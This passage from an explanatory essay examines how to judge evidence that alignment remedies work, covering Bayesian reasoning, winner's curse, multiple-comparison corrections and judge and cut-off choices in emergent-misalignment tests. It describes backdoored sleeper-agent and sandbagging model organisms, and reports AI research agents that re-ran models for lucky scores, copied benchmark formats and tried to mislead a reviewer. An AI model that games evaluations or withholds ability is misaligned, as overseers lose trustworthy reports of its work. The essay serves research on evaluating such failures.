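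The team also trained the treated models on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples. On GPT-OSS-20B, this raised the cheating rate after plain reinforcement learning from 6.6% to 12.4%. On Qwen3-4B, where plain reinforcement learning had failed and left cheating at 74.8%, the same examples lowered it to 5.2%, close to the 4.0% that the team's own method ended at. Anyone who had added these examples to the failed method could have reported that it removed the cheating. Because the two organisms responded in opposite ways, researchers should also run controls on every organism they use.

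### When the testbed is too hard

A testbed can also be so robust that good methods fail on it. One of the rebuilt sleeper agents, a Llama-3.1-8B model, kept its backdoor through everything the team tried, including training at learning rates too high for practical use. If every testbed were like this, researchers might abandon methods that would have worked on a real model.

When a method fails, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds that it is good by the probability that a good method fails divided by the probability that a useless one fails. Suppose good methods pass 90% of the time and useless ones 5%. A failure then lowers confidence that the method is good from 10% to about 1%. Suppose instead that the testbed is so hard that good methods pass 10% of the time and useless ones 1%. Starting from the same 10%, a pass is still strong evidence and raises confidence to 53%, but a failure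 is almost uninformative and lowers it only to 9%, because most good methods also fail.

Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, tried to build an organism that avoids both errors. It looks for security flaws in code but does not report those that a weaker overseer would miss, a form of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). For comparison, the team rebuilt several earlier kinds of sandbagging organism. One built by prompting reported none of the hard flaws at first and 53% of them after 64 steps of training on ordinary chat. A password-locked one went from 1% to 31%. The unmodified model found only 32% after the same training, so the password-locked organism had recovered nearly all the ability that the training left intact.

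The team's own organism reported only 3% after those 64 steps. The researchers achieved this by repeatedly simulating untargeted training and teaching the organism to keep withholding afterwards. It also withstood pirate training, which they had not simulated. But an organism trained to resist further training may also resist good remedies that rely on further training, so when a remedy fails on it, the result is hard to interpret.

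A similar problem arises if an organism has lost the ability to find the flaws. No method can then make it report them, so a failure doesn't show whether the method works. Finke and colleagues checked for this by reading the organism's private reasoning, where it still named the hard flaws about as often as the unmodified model did in its own.

Drug regulators use the term assay sensitivity for a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one, according to EFSPI (2024), a European federation of pharmaceutical statisticians. A testbed needs the same ability, which researchers can check by adding a positive control, a treatment that should work. For a backdoor with a known trigger, they could train the model on triggered prompts with good answers. He and colleagues did the equivalent for their hint-following organisms and reduced cheating to 5.9%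 and 3.9%, so both were clearly treatable. If the positive control passes on a testbed and the negative controls fail, then both a pass and a failure by a new method can be informative.

### Where the prior should come from

Confidence after a pass is sensitive to the prior, as the table shows for good methods that pass 90% of the time.

| Prior probability | False-pass rate 5% | False-pass rate 50% |
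|---|---|---|
| 2% | 27% | 4% |
| 10% | 67% | 17% |
| 30% | 89% | 44% |

Using a replication rate from another science as the prior would count the original success twice, because the findings had already passed a test before they were replicated. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* reports that large projects in the social sciences successfully replicated around half of the findings they tested. That 50% is closer to the confidence after a pass than to the prior. If the odds after a pass were even, the prior was about 5% with a likelihood ratio of 18, and 36% with a ratio of 1.8. The same replication rate can therefore come from unlikely ideas and strict tests or from plausible ideas and lenient tests.

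Another option is to ask experts how likely the method is to work. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled forecasts for 103 published findings and concluded that researchers have useful knowledge about which ones will replicate. But forecasters did poorly in *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, which covered 22 hypotheses tested in newly designed experiments. A new removal method is more like a new experiment than a replication, so expert estimates of its chances deserve less trust. The experts should also give their estimates before they see the result.

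The most relevant evidence is the record of earlier defences. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing safeguards have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning. That supports a low prior for any claim that a repair is durable. It is weaker evidence about the running example, because that method only has to work on another organism, not survive an attacker.

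Researchers can report a result usefully without settling on a prior if they publish the results of their controls and the likelihood ratio, and let readers supply their own prior. The study of 22 hypotheses counted a hypothesis as supported only if the Bayes factor was at least 10. If good methods pass 90% of the time, a removal claim meets that standard only when the false-pass rate is 9% or lower.

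## Picking the best of many attempts

The fictional team tried 40 variants of its method and reported the best, but the earlier 67% confidence was calculated as if it had tried only one. Trying many variants creates two problems that need different corrections. It raises the chance that at least one variant passes by luck, and it inflates the best variant's score above its true performance.

### The chance of a lucky pass

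Suppose a useless variant passes with probability α. If a team tries m independent variants, the probability that they all fail is (1 − α)^m, so the probability that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − α)^m

At a false-pass rate of 5%, 40 useless variants have an 87% chance of producing at least one pass.

Suppose all 40 variants depend on the same underlying idea. If the idea has general value, each variant independently passes 90% of the time, and if it has none, each passes 5% of the time. Over 40 tries, an idea with general value is practically certain to produce at least one pass, but an idea without it also does so about 87% of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 ÷ 0.87, or about 1.15, and a reader who learns only that the best of 40 variants passed should raise their confidence in the idea from 10% to about 11%.

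Real variants are rarely independent. Many differ only in a learning rate or a few hundred training examples, so they tend to pass or fail together. If the 40 variants amount to five independent ones, the chance of a lucky pass is 23% and confidence after a pass is about 33%.

| Independent attempts | Chance of at least one lucky pass | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 67% |
| 5 | 23% | 33% |
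| 20 | 64% | 15% |
| 40 | 87% | 11% |

The fictional team cannot easily tell which row applies. It would need to know whether its variants succeed and fail on the same organisms, and it has only one organism.

### Correcting for the number of tests

The usual remedy is to demand stronger evidence from each test. Three corrections are common, and all of them start from the p-values of the m tests:

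- The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 40 tests and an overall limit of 5%, each p-value must be below 0.00125. This keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent, but it also misses many real effects.
- Holm's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first one that fails. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never finds fewer effects.
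- The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the positive results to a chosen level q. It finds the largest rank i at which the i-th smallest p-value is no more than iq/m, then accepts that result and every result with a smaller p-value. The basic version assumes that the tests are independent.

*Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) compares results with and without correction, using real data from a programme for premature and underweight babies at eight sites. Without correction, the programme had a statistically significant effect on test scores at seven sites. The effect was significant at six sites after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction and at five after Bonferroni.

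Bonferroni and Holm suit a team that will publish only its best method, because a single false positive would ruin the claim. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a team that is screening many methods and will retest the ones that pass.

No correction to the p-value can solve this problem, because the p-value only accounts for luck in the draw of prompts. A fall from 90% to 4% on 200 prompts has such a small p-value that the fictional team would easily pass a Bonferroni test, which multiplies it by 40. But the team also had 40 chances to find a variant that happens to suit this organism, and the false-pass rate accounts for those.

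To get the overall chance of a lucky pass down to 5%, the team would need a false-pass rate of about 0.125% per variant. Demonstrating such a low rate would take roughly 2,400 negative controls, all of them failing. Testing only the winner on a second organism takes much less work. If the false-pass rate there is also 5% and the winner passes, the likelihood ratio is 18 again and confidence rises from 11% to 70%. This assumes that a useless variant that passed on the first organism by luck is no more likely than other useless variants to pass on the second.

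### Why the winner's score is too high

A variant's score is its true quality plus noise. The variant with the highest score usually ranks first partly because of quality and partly because of luck. The luck will not repeat, so the score tends to overstate the variant's quality. This bias is called the winner's curse.

Its size is easiest to calculate when all k variants are equally good, so that only noise separates them. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best score beats the true value by σ times the expected maximum of k standard normal draws. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximation for this maximum when k is large:

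(1 − γ)·Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/k) + γ·Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(ke))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, γ is about 0.577, and e is about 2.718. A simpler upper bound is √(2 ln k). The expected maximum is about 1.2 for five variants, 2.2 for 40 and 2.65 for 150, so the first few attempts add most of the bias.

In the running example, luck in which prompts were drawn matters little. If the organism's true misbehavior rate were 8% under all 40 variants, the best variant would typically score about 4%, which is what the team reported. A true rate of 8% would still be a large improvement on 90%.

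The bias is much larger for a claim about new organisms, because the noise then includes how well a variant happens to suit the organism tested. The standard correction is shrinkage, which pulls each score towards the average of all the variants:

estimate = average + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (score − average)

Here τ is the standard deviation of true quality between variants, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The fraction is close to 1 when the variants differ a lot and the noise is small, so the winner keeps nearly all of its lead, but it keeps almost none when the variants are nearly equal and the noise is large.

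Suppose the team's 40 variants reduced misbehaviour by 30 percentage points on average, with τ at 15 points and σ at 20. (This σ is lower than the 26 points in the earlier illustration because it excludes luck that all the variants share, such as an organism that is easy to repair, which does not affect which variant wins.) The fraction of the winner's lead that should carry over is 225/625, or 0.36. The winner's reduction of 86 points beat the average by 56, so about 20 of those points should carry over. The best estimate for a new organism is therefore a reduction of 50 points, which would leave misbehaviour at around 40% instead of 4%.

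Even 40% could be optimistic. If the organism is fragile, the average itself is too good, and shrinking an estimate towards it does not remove the bias. Only negative controls or tests on other organisms would reveal the fragility.

Gelman and colleagues illustrate shrinkage with a study of coaching for the SAT, an American university admissions test, in eight schools. In the school with the largest gain, coaching seemed to raise scores by 28 points, with a standard error of 15. The results varied between schools about as much as they would by chance alone, so shrinkage reduced that school's estimate to 11 points.

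### A correction from finance

Investment researchers have the same problem, because a computer can quickly test thousands of trading strategies on past prices. They usually rank strategies by the Sharpe ratio, the average return above a risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. Bailey and colleagues calculate that someone who tries ten worthless strategies on one year of data should expect the best to have an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.57. With five years of data, anyone who tries more than 45 independent strategies is almost guaranteed to find a worthless one with a ratio of 1.

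Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turn this into a correction. It first calculates the best ratio to expect from N worthless strategies:

SR₀ = √V × (expected maximum of N standard normal draws)

V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across all the strategies tried. The deflated Sharpe ratio then measures how far the winner's ratio, SR, exceeds SR₀:

Φ( (SR − SR₀)·√(T − 1) ÷ √(1 − skew·SR + ¼(kurt − 1)·SR²) )

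T is the number of returns, and Φ converts the result into a probability. The skewness and kurtosis terms account for lopsided and extreme returns, which make a Sharpe ratio less reliable. A common pass mark is 0.95.

An investor who sees only the winning strategy cannot calculate SR₀, because the formula requires N and V. Bailey and colleagues complain that analysts rarely report how many strategies they tried. When the strategies resemble one another, N should be the number of effectively independent ones, which analysts can estimate from the correlations between returns.

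The same reasoning applies to misbehaviour scores. In the illustration above, the 40 variants' scores have a total standard deviation of 25 points (the square root of 15² + 20²) around an average reduction of 30. If all of that spread were noise, the best of 40 would show a reduction of about 84 points on average. The team's winner showed a reduction of 86, so its score is hardly any evidence that it is better than the other variants.

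### 1,601 methods from automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* reports the number of attempts behind its results, which makes it possible to estimate the winner's curse in a real search. Chen, Wen and Kirchner did the work in 2026 under a fellowship programme at Anthropic, using AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 as the researchers. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one GPU and used the score to choose its next idea.

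The study covers ten alignment failures: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. The target models were ordinary open-weight models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Nobody had deliberately trained the failures into them, so the doubts about artificial organisms don't apply. However, the study's winners still came from a long search.

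For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared a leaderboard. Across all runs they proposed 1,601 methods, and each winner was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this selection biases the winners' scores upwards.

They divided the tests into three roles:

- The agents optimised their score on three to five hill-climbing benchmarks for each failure. They knew the benchmarks' names but never saw the test questions.
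- A held-out benchmark stayed hidden from the agents. For the later tests, the researchers took the leading methods on the leaderboard and chose the one with the best held-out score.
- Petri, an automated audit in which one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and a judge scores the conversation from 1 to 10, played no part in choosing the winner.

The held-out benchmark therefore helped to select the method, and Petri was the clean test of it. The held-out results the study reports are also clean, because they come from the top method on the leaderboard, before this selection.

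Before training, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method and the reasons for it. The system froze this text before any result came in, so an agent could not invent a new rationale to fit a good score. A monitor also compared the paper with the code and rejected methods whose code differed materially from the description.

After the runs, another monitor searched the agents' work for cheating and flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of the 39, an agent had run the same model again hoping for a higher score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten attempts copied a benchmark's format into the training data and eight tried to mislead the reviewer, with some overlap between the categories. Only one flagged attempt, a lucky re-run of an already effective method, reached a top three, and none became a reported winner.

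### How much of the winners' scores could be luck

The benchmarks have about 200 test items on average. At a score near 50%, the standard error on 200 items is 3.5 percentage points. If 150 methods were equally good, the highest score on a single benchmark would exceed their true score by 2.65 standard errors, or about 9 points.

The study's headline score is not a percentage of correct answers, however. For each benchmark, it measures the share of the available improvement that a method achieves:

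(score − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline)

With a baseline of 50%, this rescaling doubles the gain from luck, from 9 points to about 19. With a baseline of 80%, it multiplies differences by five, so a standard error of 2.8 points becomes 14.

Combining several benchmarks, by contrast, reduces the inflation. With four benchmarks, a baseline of 50% and similar gains on each, averaging halves the noise and brings the inflation back down to about 9 points on the new scale. The inflation is roughly 11 points with three benchmarks and 8 with five. For comparison, the best sycophancy method achieved 26.4% of the available improvement.

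The study uses a geometric mean instead of an ordinary average. The geometric mean drops to zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so it is hard for a worthless method to score above zero. But it is also most sensitive to the weakest benchmark, so when the gains are uneven, averaging cancels less of the noise.

These figures are rough. All the methods were tested on the same items, so some of the sampling error was common to all of them and could not favor any one method, which would reduce the inflation. Random variation between training runs would increase it.

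### What the later tests settle

For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. If these methods had no real effect, each would have about an even chance of doing so, and all ten would succeed only about once in 1,024 times. The chosen methods also beat the untrained models on almost every Petri comparison, and their held-out gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times larger. Luck on the leaderboard is therefore very unlikely to explain the improvements.

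It is much less clear that the winners are better than the runners-up. For two failures, Chen and colleagues ran Petri audits, where lower scores are safer, on methods from different parts of the leaderboard.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
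| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

On deception, the winner did no better than a method from the middle of the leaderboard, and on prompt injection it did only slightly better. The winner's curse predicts this pattern when many good methods have similar true quality, although Chen and colleagues caution that testing only four methods per failure cannot rule out slow, continuing gains. Until someone tests more methods, it is sensible to expect the winner to perform about as well as a typical method from the upper half.

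A further experiment shows that search can exploit more than random noise. One team of agents optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark, and its winning method achieved 70.9% of the available improvement. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method achieved −11.9% and 2.0%. A gain of 70.9% is far too large to be luck with 200 items, so the method did solve the first benchmark, but by exploiting something peculiar to it. An estimate of σ based only on test items does not account for this effect.

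Selection may also have hidden a loss of general ability. The study rejected any method that significantly reduced general ability, but with 200 instruction-following questions it could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores on that test fell for all ten winners. Each drop was small enough to be chance, but all ten together are hard to attribute to chance, even though some of the runs shared a target model.

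The comparison with humans needs a larger discount. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But each comparison is between the best of about 150 attempts and the best of about four, and the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. If all the methods were equally good and their scores equally noisy, the best score in the larger group would still be about 1.6 standard errors higher on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison either.

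In the study's last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 ways of training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The 65% is probably somewhat too high, because it comes from Petri, which also supplied the score that Sonnet 5 was optimising. The other experiments are more convincing because they tested the results independently.

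Anthropic notes in its summary of the study that Petri is only a proxy for misbehaviour in real use, and that nobody tested whether the gains survive extensive further training. An earlier Anthropic study with automated researchers gives reason for caution. The news site The Decoder reported that the best method from that study scored 0.94 on maths tasks but 0.47 on code, and that its advantage vanished in production.

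### Do unseen attempts matter if the data are the same?

Suppose two teams test the same variant and both report 8 bad answers in 200. One team tested nothing else, while the other also tested 39 variants that it never mentions. Statisticians disagree about whether a reader who learns about the other 39 should trust the second team's result less.

According to the likelihood principle, the reader should not. Under this principle, all the evidence in a set of data lies in the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under each possible value of the unknown quantity. Both teams have the same data on this variant, so they have the same evidence about it. Standard Bayesian analysis leads to the same conclusion, with the odd result that picking out the largest of many averages doesn't change what one should believe about it. Senn (2008) calls this "Dawid's selection paradox",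 after the statistician Philip Dawid. A later post, *Dawid's Selection Paradox* (Senn, 2013), quotes Dawid, who attributes the paradox to the mathematically convenient priors that Bayesians often use for such problems.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo takes the opposite view. She holds that a claim is well supported only if it has passed a severe test, meaning one it would probably have failed if it were false. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) puts this negatively, saying that a pass does not support a claim that would probably have passed even if it were false. The second team's real test was "try 40 variants and report the best", which a useless method passes 87% of the time. Mayo therefore wants readers to examine the whole process, including the parts that researchers did not report, as *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity* (2024) explains.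 In *Frequentist statistics as a theory of inductive inference*, Mayo and Cox (2006) base this on the general rule that data are strong evidence against a hypothesis only if a result that fit it better would very probably have occurred if the hypothesis were true.

Rubin (2026) objects in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* that an error rate belongs to a particular claim. If a researcher tests 20 separate hypotheses at the 5% level and reports one, the chance of a false positive on the reported hypothesis is still 5%. The chance of at least one false positive among the 20 is 64%, but that rate applies only to the claim that at least one of the 20 effects is real. Rubin accepts that hiding the other results can still mislead readers about the wider theory.

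This distinction matters for removal claims. Rubin's 5% may be the right figure for "Variant 23 reduces misbehaviour on this organism", which is a claim about one variant. Papers about removal methods usually make a broader claim, such as "Our approach works". Any of the 40 variants could have supported that claim, so the 87% applies.

Gelman and colleagues would replace the penalty for multiple tests with a multilevel model, which estimates all the effects together and shrinks them towards one another. They simulated the eight-schools study 1,000 times with small true differences between schools. Ordinary tests found at least one significant difference in 47% of the simulations, and the multilevel model found one in 5%. They concede that a Bonferroni correction can be reasonable when the true effects are close to zero, as with a claim that attractive parents have more daughters, which rested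 on one of about 20 possible comparisons.

A multilevel model makes the penalty unnecessary, but the unseen attempts still matter because the model uses the spread of all the results to estimate how much to shrink each one. If the second team hides 39 of its scores, a reader has to guess both the average and τ.

Other Bayesians reply that the analysis should account for the selection. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) treats a selected result as truncated data, because results that were not selected never reach the reader. It shows that an adjustment is necessary when the unknown quantity is a fixed constant or the prior is non-informative. A non-informative prior favours no particular value, so it provides no shrinkage and does not correct the winner's curse. *Bayesian selective inference* (Rasines and Young, 2020) likewise argues that Bayesians generally need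 an adjustment for their conclusions to be right as often as claimed over repeated use.

Much of the dispute depends on how the attempts were generated. García Rasines's lecture notes, *Selective Inference*, describe two cases from the statistician Daniel Yekutieli. In the first, the quantity of interest stays fixed and researchers keep drawing new data until they get a result that qualifies. In the second, they draw a new quantity along with each new set of data.

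In the running example, the two cases give very different answers. Suppose the team had tested 40 unrelated methods, each with its own 10% chance of working. A randomly chosen pass would be genuine 67% of the time, as in the earlier count of 1,000 methods, just as if the team had tested only one method. The other 39 attempts would not matter, as the likelihood principle implies.

Suppose the team ran one method 40 times and reported the best run. A useless method would pass at least once 87% of the time, so confidence that the method works is only 11%. If the team had been willing to continue until a run passed, a pass would have been inevitable whether or not the method worked, and confidence would stay at 10%. The agents that re-ran the same model in Chen and colleagues' study did this on a small scale.

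Variants of a single method fall somewhere between these cases, and the number of attempts alone does not show where. The full set of results is far more informative. Suppose the variants either all work or all don't, and their results are otherwise independent. Out of 40 variants, about 2 should pass if the method is useless and about 36 if it is good. Two passes would then be strong evidence against the fictional team's claim, and 35 would be strong evidence for it, even though the winning score would be 4% in both cases.

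## Choices of question, judge and threshold

The fictional team's 4% depends on its method and its organism, but also on its choice of the 200 prompts, the judge, and the score below which an answer counts as misbehaviour. Other reasonable choices could have produced a different figure, even if the team had tried only one variant and run only one analysis.

### How a single analysis can mislead

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, use that phrase for all the analyses that researchers might have run if their data had looked different. They write a test result as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ stands for every choice about exclusions, coding and comparisons. Three ways of working then look like this:

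- **Preregistered test:** the researchers fix φ before they see the data, and compute T(y; φ).
- **Forking paths:** they compute one test, but the data influence which one, so the result is T(y; φ(y)).
- **Fishing:** they compute T(y; φ) for many values of φ and report the best.

Picking the best of 40 variants is a form of fishing. With forking paths, researchers run only one test, but the chance of a false positive depends on how they would have analyzed different data.

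Gelman and Loken describe a study that linked men's arm size and social class to their views on redistributing wealth. The main result was not significant in the American sample when the researchers used the full opinion scale from their Danish sample. They noticed that two items were unreliable among Americans, and the result became significant once they removed them. Unreliability is a good reason to drop an item, but the researchers would have had less reason to look for bad items if the full scale had given a significant result. Dropping an odd question from a misalignment test can likewise make a result significant.

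In the running example, suppose the team had tried a single variant and had two reasonable judges available. The team uses the first judge. If the method fails, the team reads the answers, notices that the judge marked some harmless ones as misaligned, and switches to the second. If the false-pass rate is 5% with each judge and the judges err independently, a useless method passes 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, of the time. A good method, which passes 90% of the time with each judge, passes 99% of the time with both available. The likelihood ratio falls from 18 to about 10, and confidence after a pass falls from 67% to 53%. The lower figure applies even if the method passed with the first judge and the team never used the second. In practice, two judges scoring the same answers mostly agree, so confidence would fall less.

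Gelman and Loken add that forking paths matter less when real differences are large and measurements are precise. A fall from 90% to 4%, for example, would show up with any sensible judge. Results on emergent misalignment are more vulnerable because many of the reported rates are only a few per cent.

### What researchers have to choose

A misalignment rate depends on at least six choices:

- **Questions.** According to Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, many studies of emergent misalignment use about 50 questions, and some use fewer than ten.
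- **Format and length.** A prompt can be a short question, an unfinished sentence or a long conversation. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Dickson in which the measured rate was highly sensitive to the format of the response.
- **Sampling.** Researchers set the temperature (how random the model's answers are) and the number of answers per question. More answers don't replace more questions.
- **Judge.** The judge's instructions matter as well as the model. A widely used version tells the judge that the researcher is "worried it might be harmful for humans", which Gupta and colleagues consider leading.
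- **Cut-offs.** The usual ones are 30 for alignment and 50 for coherence.
- **Exclusions.** Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, drop refusals, incoherent answers and answers that consist of code, then calculate the rate among the rest.

Excluding incoherent answers can change the measured rate of misalignment more than expected. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on unpopular artistic preferences and collected 1,200 answers to the usual eight questions. The judge rated 918 of them coherent, and 54 of those misaligned. That is 5.9% of the coherent answers but 4.5% of all answers. A supposed remedy could also lower the rate by making misaligned answers incoherent, which would exclude them from the count.

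Results also depend on which bad answers count as emergent. In *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, Hao and Andrews (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on several ordinary, harmless datasets and still got a positive result for emergent misalignment with the standard method. When they read the answers, they found that the method had counted several types of response that did not fit the definition.

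### Eight questions or 48

The best-known choice in this field is the set of eight standard questions. Schreiber and Goldstein report that the original researchers selected them after the fact for "showcasing interesting behavior". The misalignment rate was 20% on these eight questions and 6% on 48 others that the researchers had preregistered.

The eight questions therefore overstate the model's rate of misbehavior on a broader set of questions by a factor of about three. The phenomenon still appears on the broader set, where the 6% rate is substantial for a model trained only on code.

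The ratio is much less informative about how well a fix works. If a method removes nine-tenths of the bad answers on both sets, the rate falls from 20% to 2% on the eight questions and from 6% to 0.6% on the 48. The drop in percentage points is more than three times as large on the eight questions, though the proportional drop is the same. A method could also work well on the selected questions and badly on the rest, or the reverse, so researchers have to test it on both sets.

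The winner's curse affects selected questions too. Their scores tend to fall on a second measurement even if nobody treats the model, which statisticians call regression to the mean. The shrinkage formula for the best of 40 variants also applies here. The two sets of questions have a combined average of 8%. Suppose researchers had picked the eight from a pool of all 56 because they scored highest, and that half of the variation between questions was noise that would not recur. The expected rate on a second measurement would be

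8 + 0.5 × (20 − 8) = 14%

A team that applied a method to a new copy of the organism and compared the result with the published 20% would then see a six-point improvement even if the method had no effect.

The size of this drift depends on what the researchers repeat. If they draw many new answers per question from the same trained model, the rates should barely move. If they train the model again with a new seed, the new copy may respond badly to different questions, and the drift could be large. Researchers can account for this by measuring an untreated copy alongside the treated one, with the same questions and judge. Both copies then drift, and the difference between their rates is the effect of the treatment.

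### Scoring the same answers again

To isolate the effect of scoring, Gupta and colleagues kept a model's answers fixed and changed only the way they scored them. They compared two judges, two ways of reading a judge's score, and two treatments of answers that scored exactly 30. These are the results for the model trained on artistic preferences:

| Judge | How the researchers read the score | Misaligned if below 30 | Misaligned if 30 or below |
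|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Single most likely number | 3.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | Average weighted by probability | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | Single number | 8.0% | 12.9% |

The highest rate is more than three times the lowest, although every row describes the same text. Nghiem and colleagues label a model dangerous if its rate is above 6%. By that standard, this model is dangerous in three of the six cells and safe in the other three. (They set their limit using a different judge, GPT-4o, which makes it even less clear how to apply it here.)

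Judges often give a score of exactly 30, so the misalignment rate can depend heavily on how that score is classified. For a model trained on legal data, the rate was 26.9% if a 30 counted as aligned and 42.0% if it counted as misaligned, so about 15% of the answers had scored exactly 30. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, avoids this problem because the result is almost never exactly 30. With this method, the legal model's misalignment rate was 32.7% under both rules.

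Running the same judge twice does not reveal how much depends on the judge. Schreiber and Goldstein's judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave identical scores 94% of the time when it scored the same completions again. Its agreement with GPT-4.1-mini on 100 completions was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.65. (Kappa is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.)

Agreement with people is better evidence, but it doesn't make a faulty question valid. Gupta and colleagues audited DeceptionBench, a set of 150 scenarios whose makers reported 97.1% agreement between the judge and human raters. In 27 scenarios, at least one version of the prompt left out a fact needed to recognize that the request called for deception. One prompt asked for a brochure advertising guaranteed overseas internships without mentioning that the internships did not exist.

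Gupta and colleagues recommend treating misalignment scores as relative measures. This suits removal claims, which compare a model before and after treatment. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* rescored 75 runs from a later phase of the study at five alignment cut-offs between 20 and 40. At every cut-off, more than 96% of the runs had less emergent misalignment than before.

The worst answers (those scoring below 20) changed less than the others. A method can lower the misalignment rate by raising answers from 28 to 32 while leaving the most harmful ones unchanged. The direction of an effect can therefore stay the same across cut-offs even when its size and practical importance vary. Researchers can check for this with almost no extra work by also reporting the share of answers below a stricter cut-off.

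### How prompt length divided the evidence on interleaving

These choices can also make a defence look effective in one paper and ineffective in another. Interleaving mixes harmless examples into the fine-tuning data to prevent misalignment. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reported that measured misalignment fell sharply as the share of safe data rose from 1% to 50%. Other researchers disagreed about whether interleaving prevents emergent misalignment.

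A paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?*, investigated the disagreement using the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The harmless data differed between studies, but no single property of that data explained the disagreement. Much of it came from the evaluation. The standard questions are short, and longer questions substantially changed the measured misalignment at both model sizes. The paper warns that the standard test may misrepresent how well proposed defences work.

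The harmless data still matter. The researchers found a region of the model's internal activity that predicted whether a set of harmless examples would work. Rewriting the examples to fall within this region substantially reduced misalignment in both models. But a team that used only short questions could easily have attributed to the data a difference that came from the test.

The content of a longer prompt can matter as well as its length. In *ContextLift* (2026), interleaving cut misalignment to 1.9–5.6% on ordinary prompts, but adding one sentence that hinted at the subject of the harmful training raised it to 18.9–58.2%.

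### A broader test: EMERGE

Domingues and colleagues built the EMERGE benchmark in response to these problems. It has 3,202 test items, about 400 for each of eight behaviours: abusive content, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. Each behaviour has its own scoring instructions, so the judge scores a specific behaviour rather than misalignment in general.

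The researchers fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, which gave 104 fine-tuned models. They removed test items on the same subject as the training data because bad medical advice from a model trained on bad medical advice, for example, is not emergent misalignment. They also measured coherence, refusals and general ability.

Twelve of the 13 datasets had a matched control model, trained on the same prompts with good answers. These controls showed almost no increase in misbehaviour, so neither the test items nor fine-tuning on those prompts was enough to produce the effect. The model that Gupta and colleagues trained on harmless but unpopular artistic preferences had a misbehaviour rate of 5.9% on the eight standard questions. Harmless controls are therefore not interchangeable, and good answers to the same prompts make a more exact control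 than unusual answers on an unrelated subject.

The eight standard questions were a good guide to the overall amount of misbehaviour but a poor guide to which behaviours had changed. Across the 104 models, results on the eight questions had a correlation of 0.84 with the average change on EMERGE. Domingues and colleagues also compared 1,317 pairs of models with identical rates on the eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, on a scale where 0 is no change and 1 is the worst possible result. The largest difference was most often in deception.

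Even a score of zero could be misleading. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a rate of 0.00 on the standard questions but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. One dataset of wrong mathematical answers also scored 0.00, with a shift of 0.31 in deception. If the same is true of remedies, a method could bring the standard rate to zero and still leave a good deal of deception. The study tested harmful training rather than remedies, so its results are a reason to measure more behaviours but do not show that any particular remedy has failed.

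The researchers recalculated their results with 15 combinations of the two cut-offs. The order of the eight models barely changed; at most, neighbouring models with similar scores swapped places. Each model's overall shift was also fairly stable in size, except for one model whose shift was practically zero. These results are compatible with the large swings that Gupta and colleagues found, because EMERGE measures changes from the original model and uses weighted scores, which avoid the problem at exactly 30.

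Another scoring choice makes more difference. EMERGE divides each increase by the room left for an increase:

(rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

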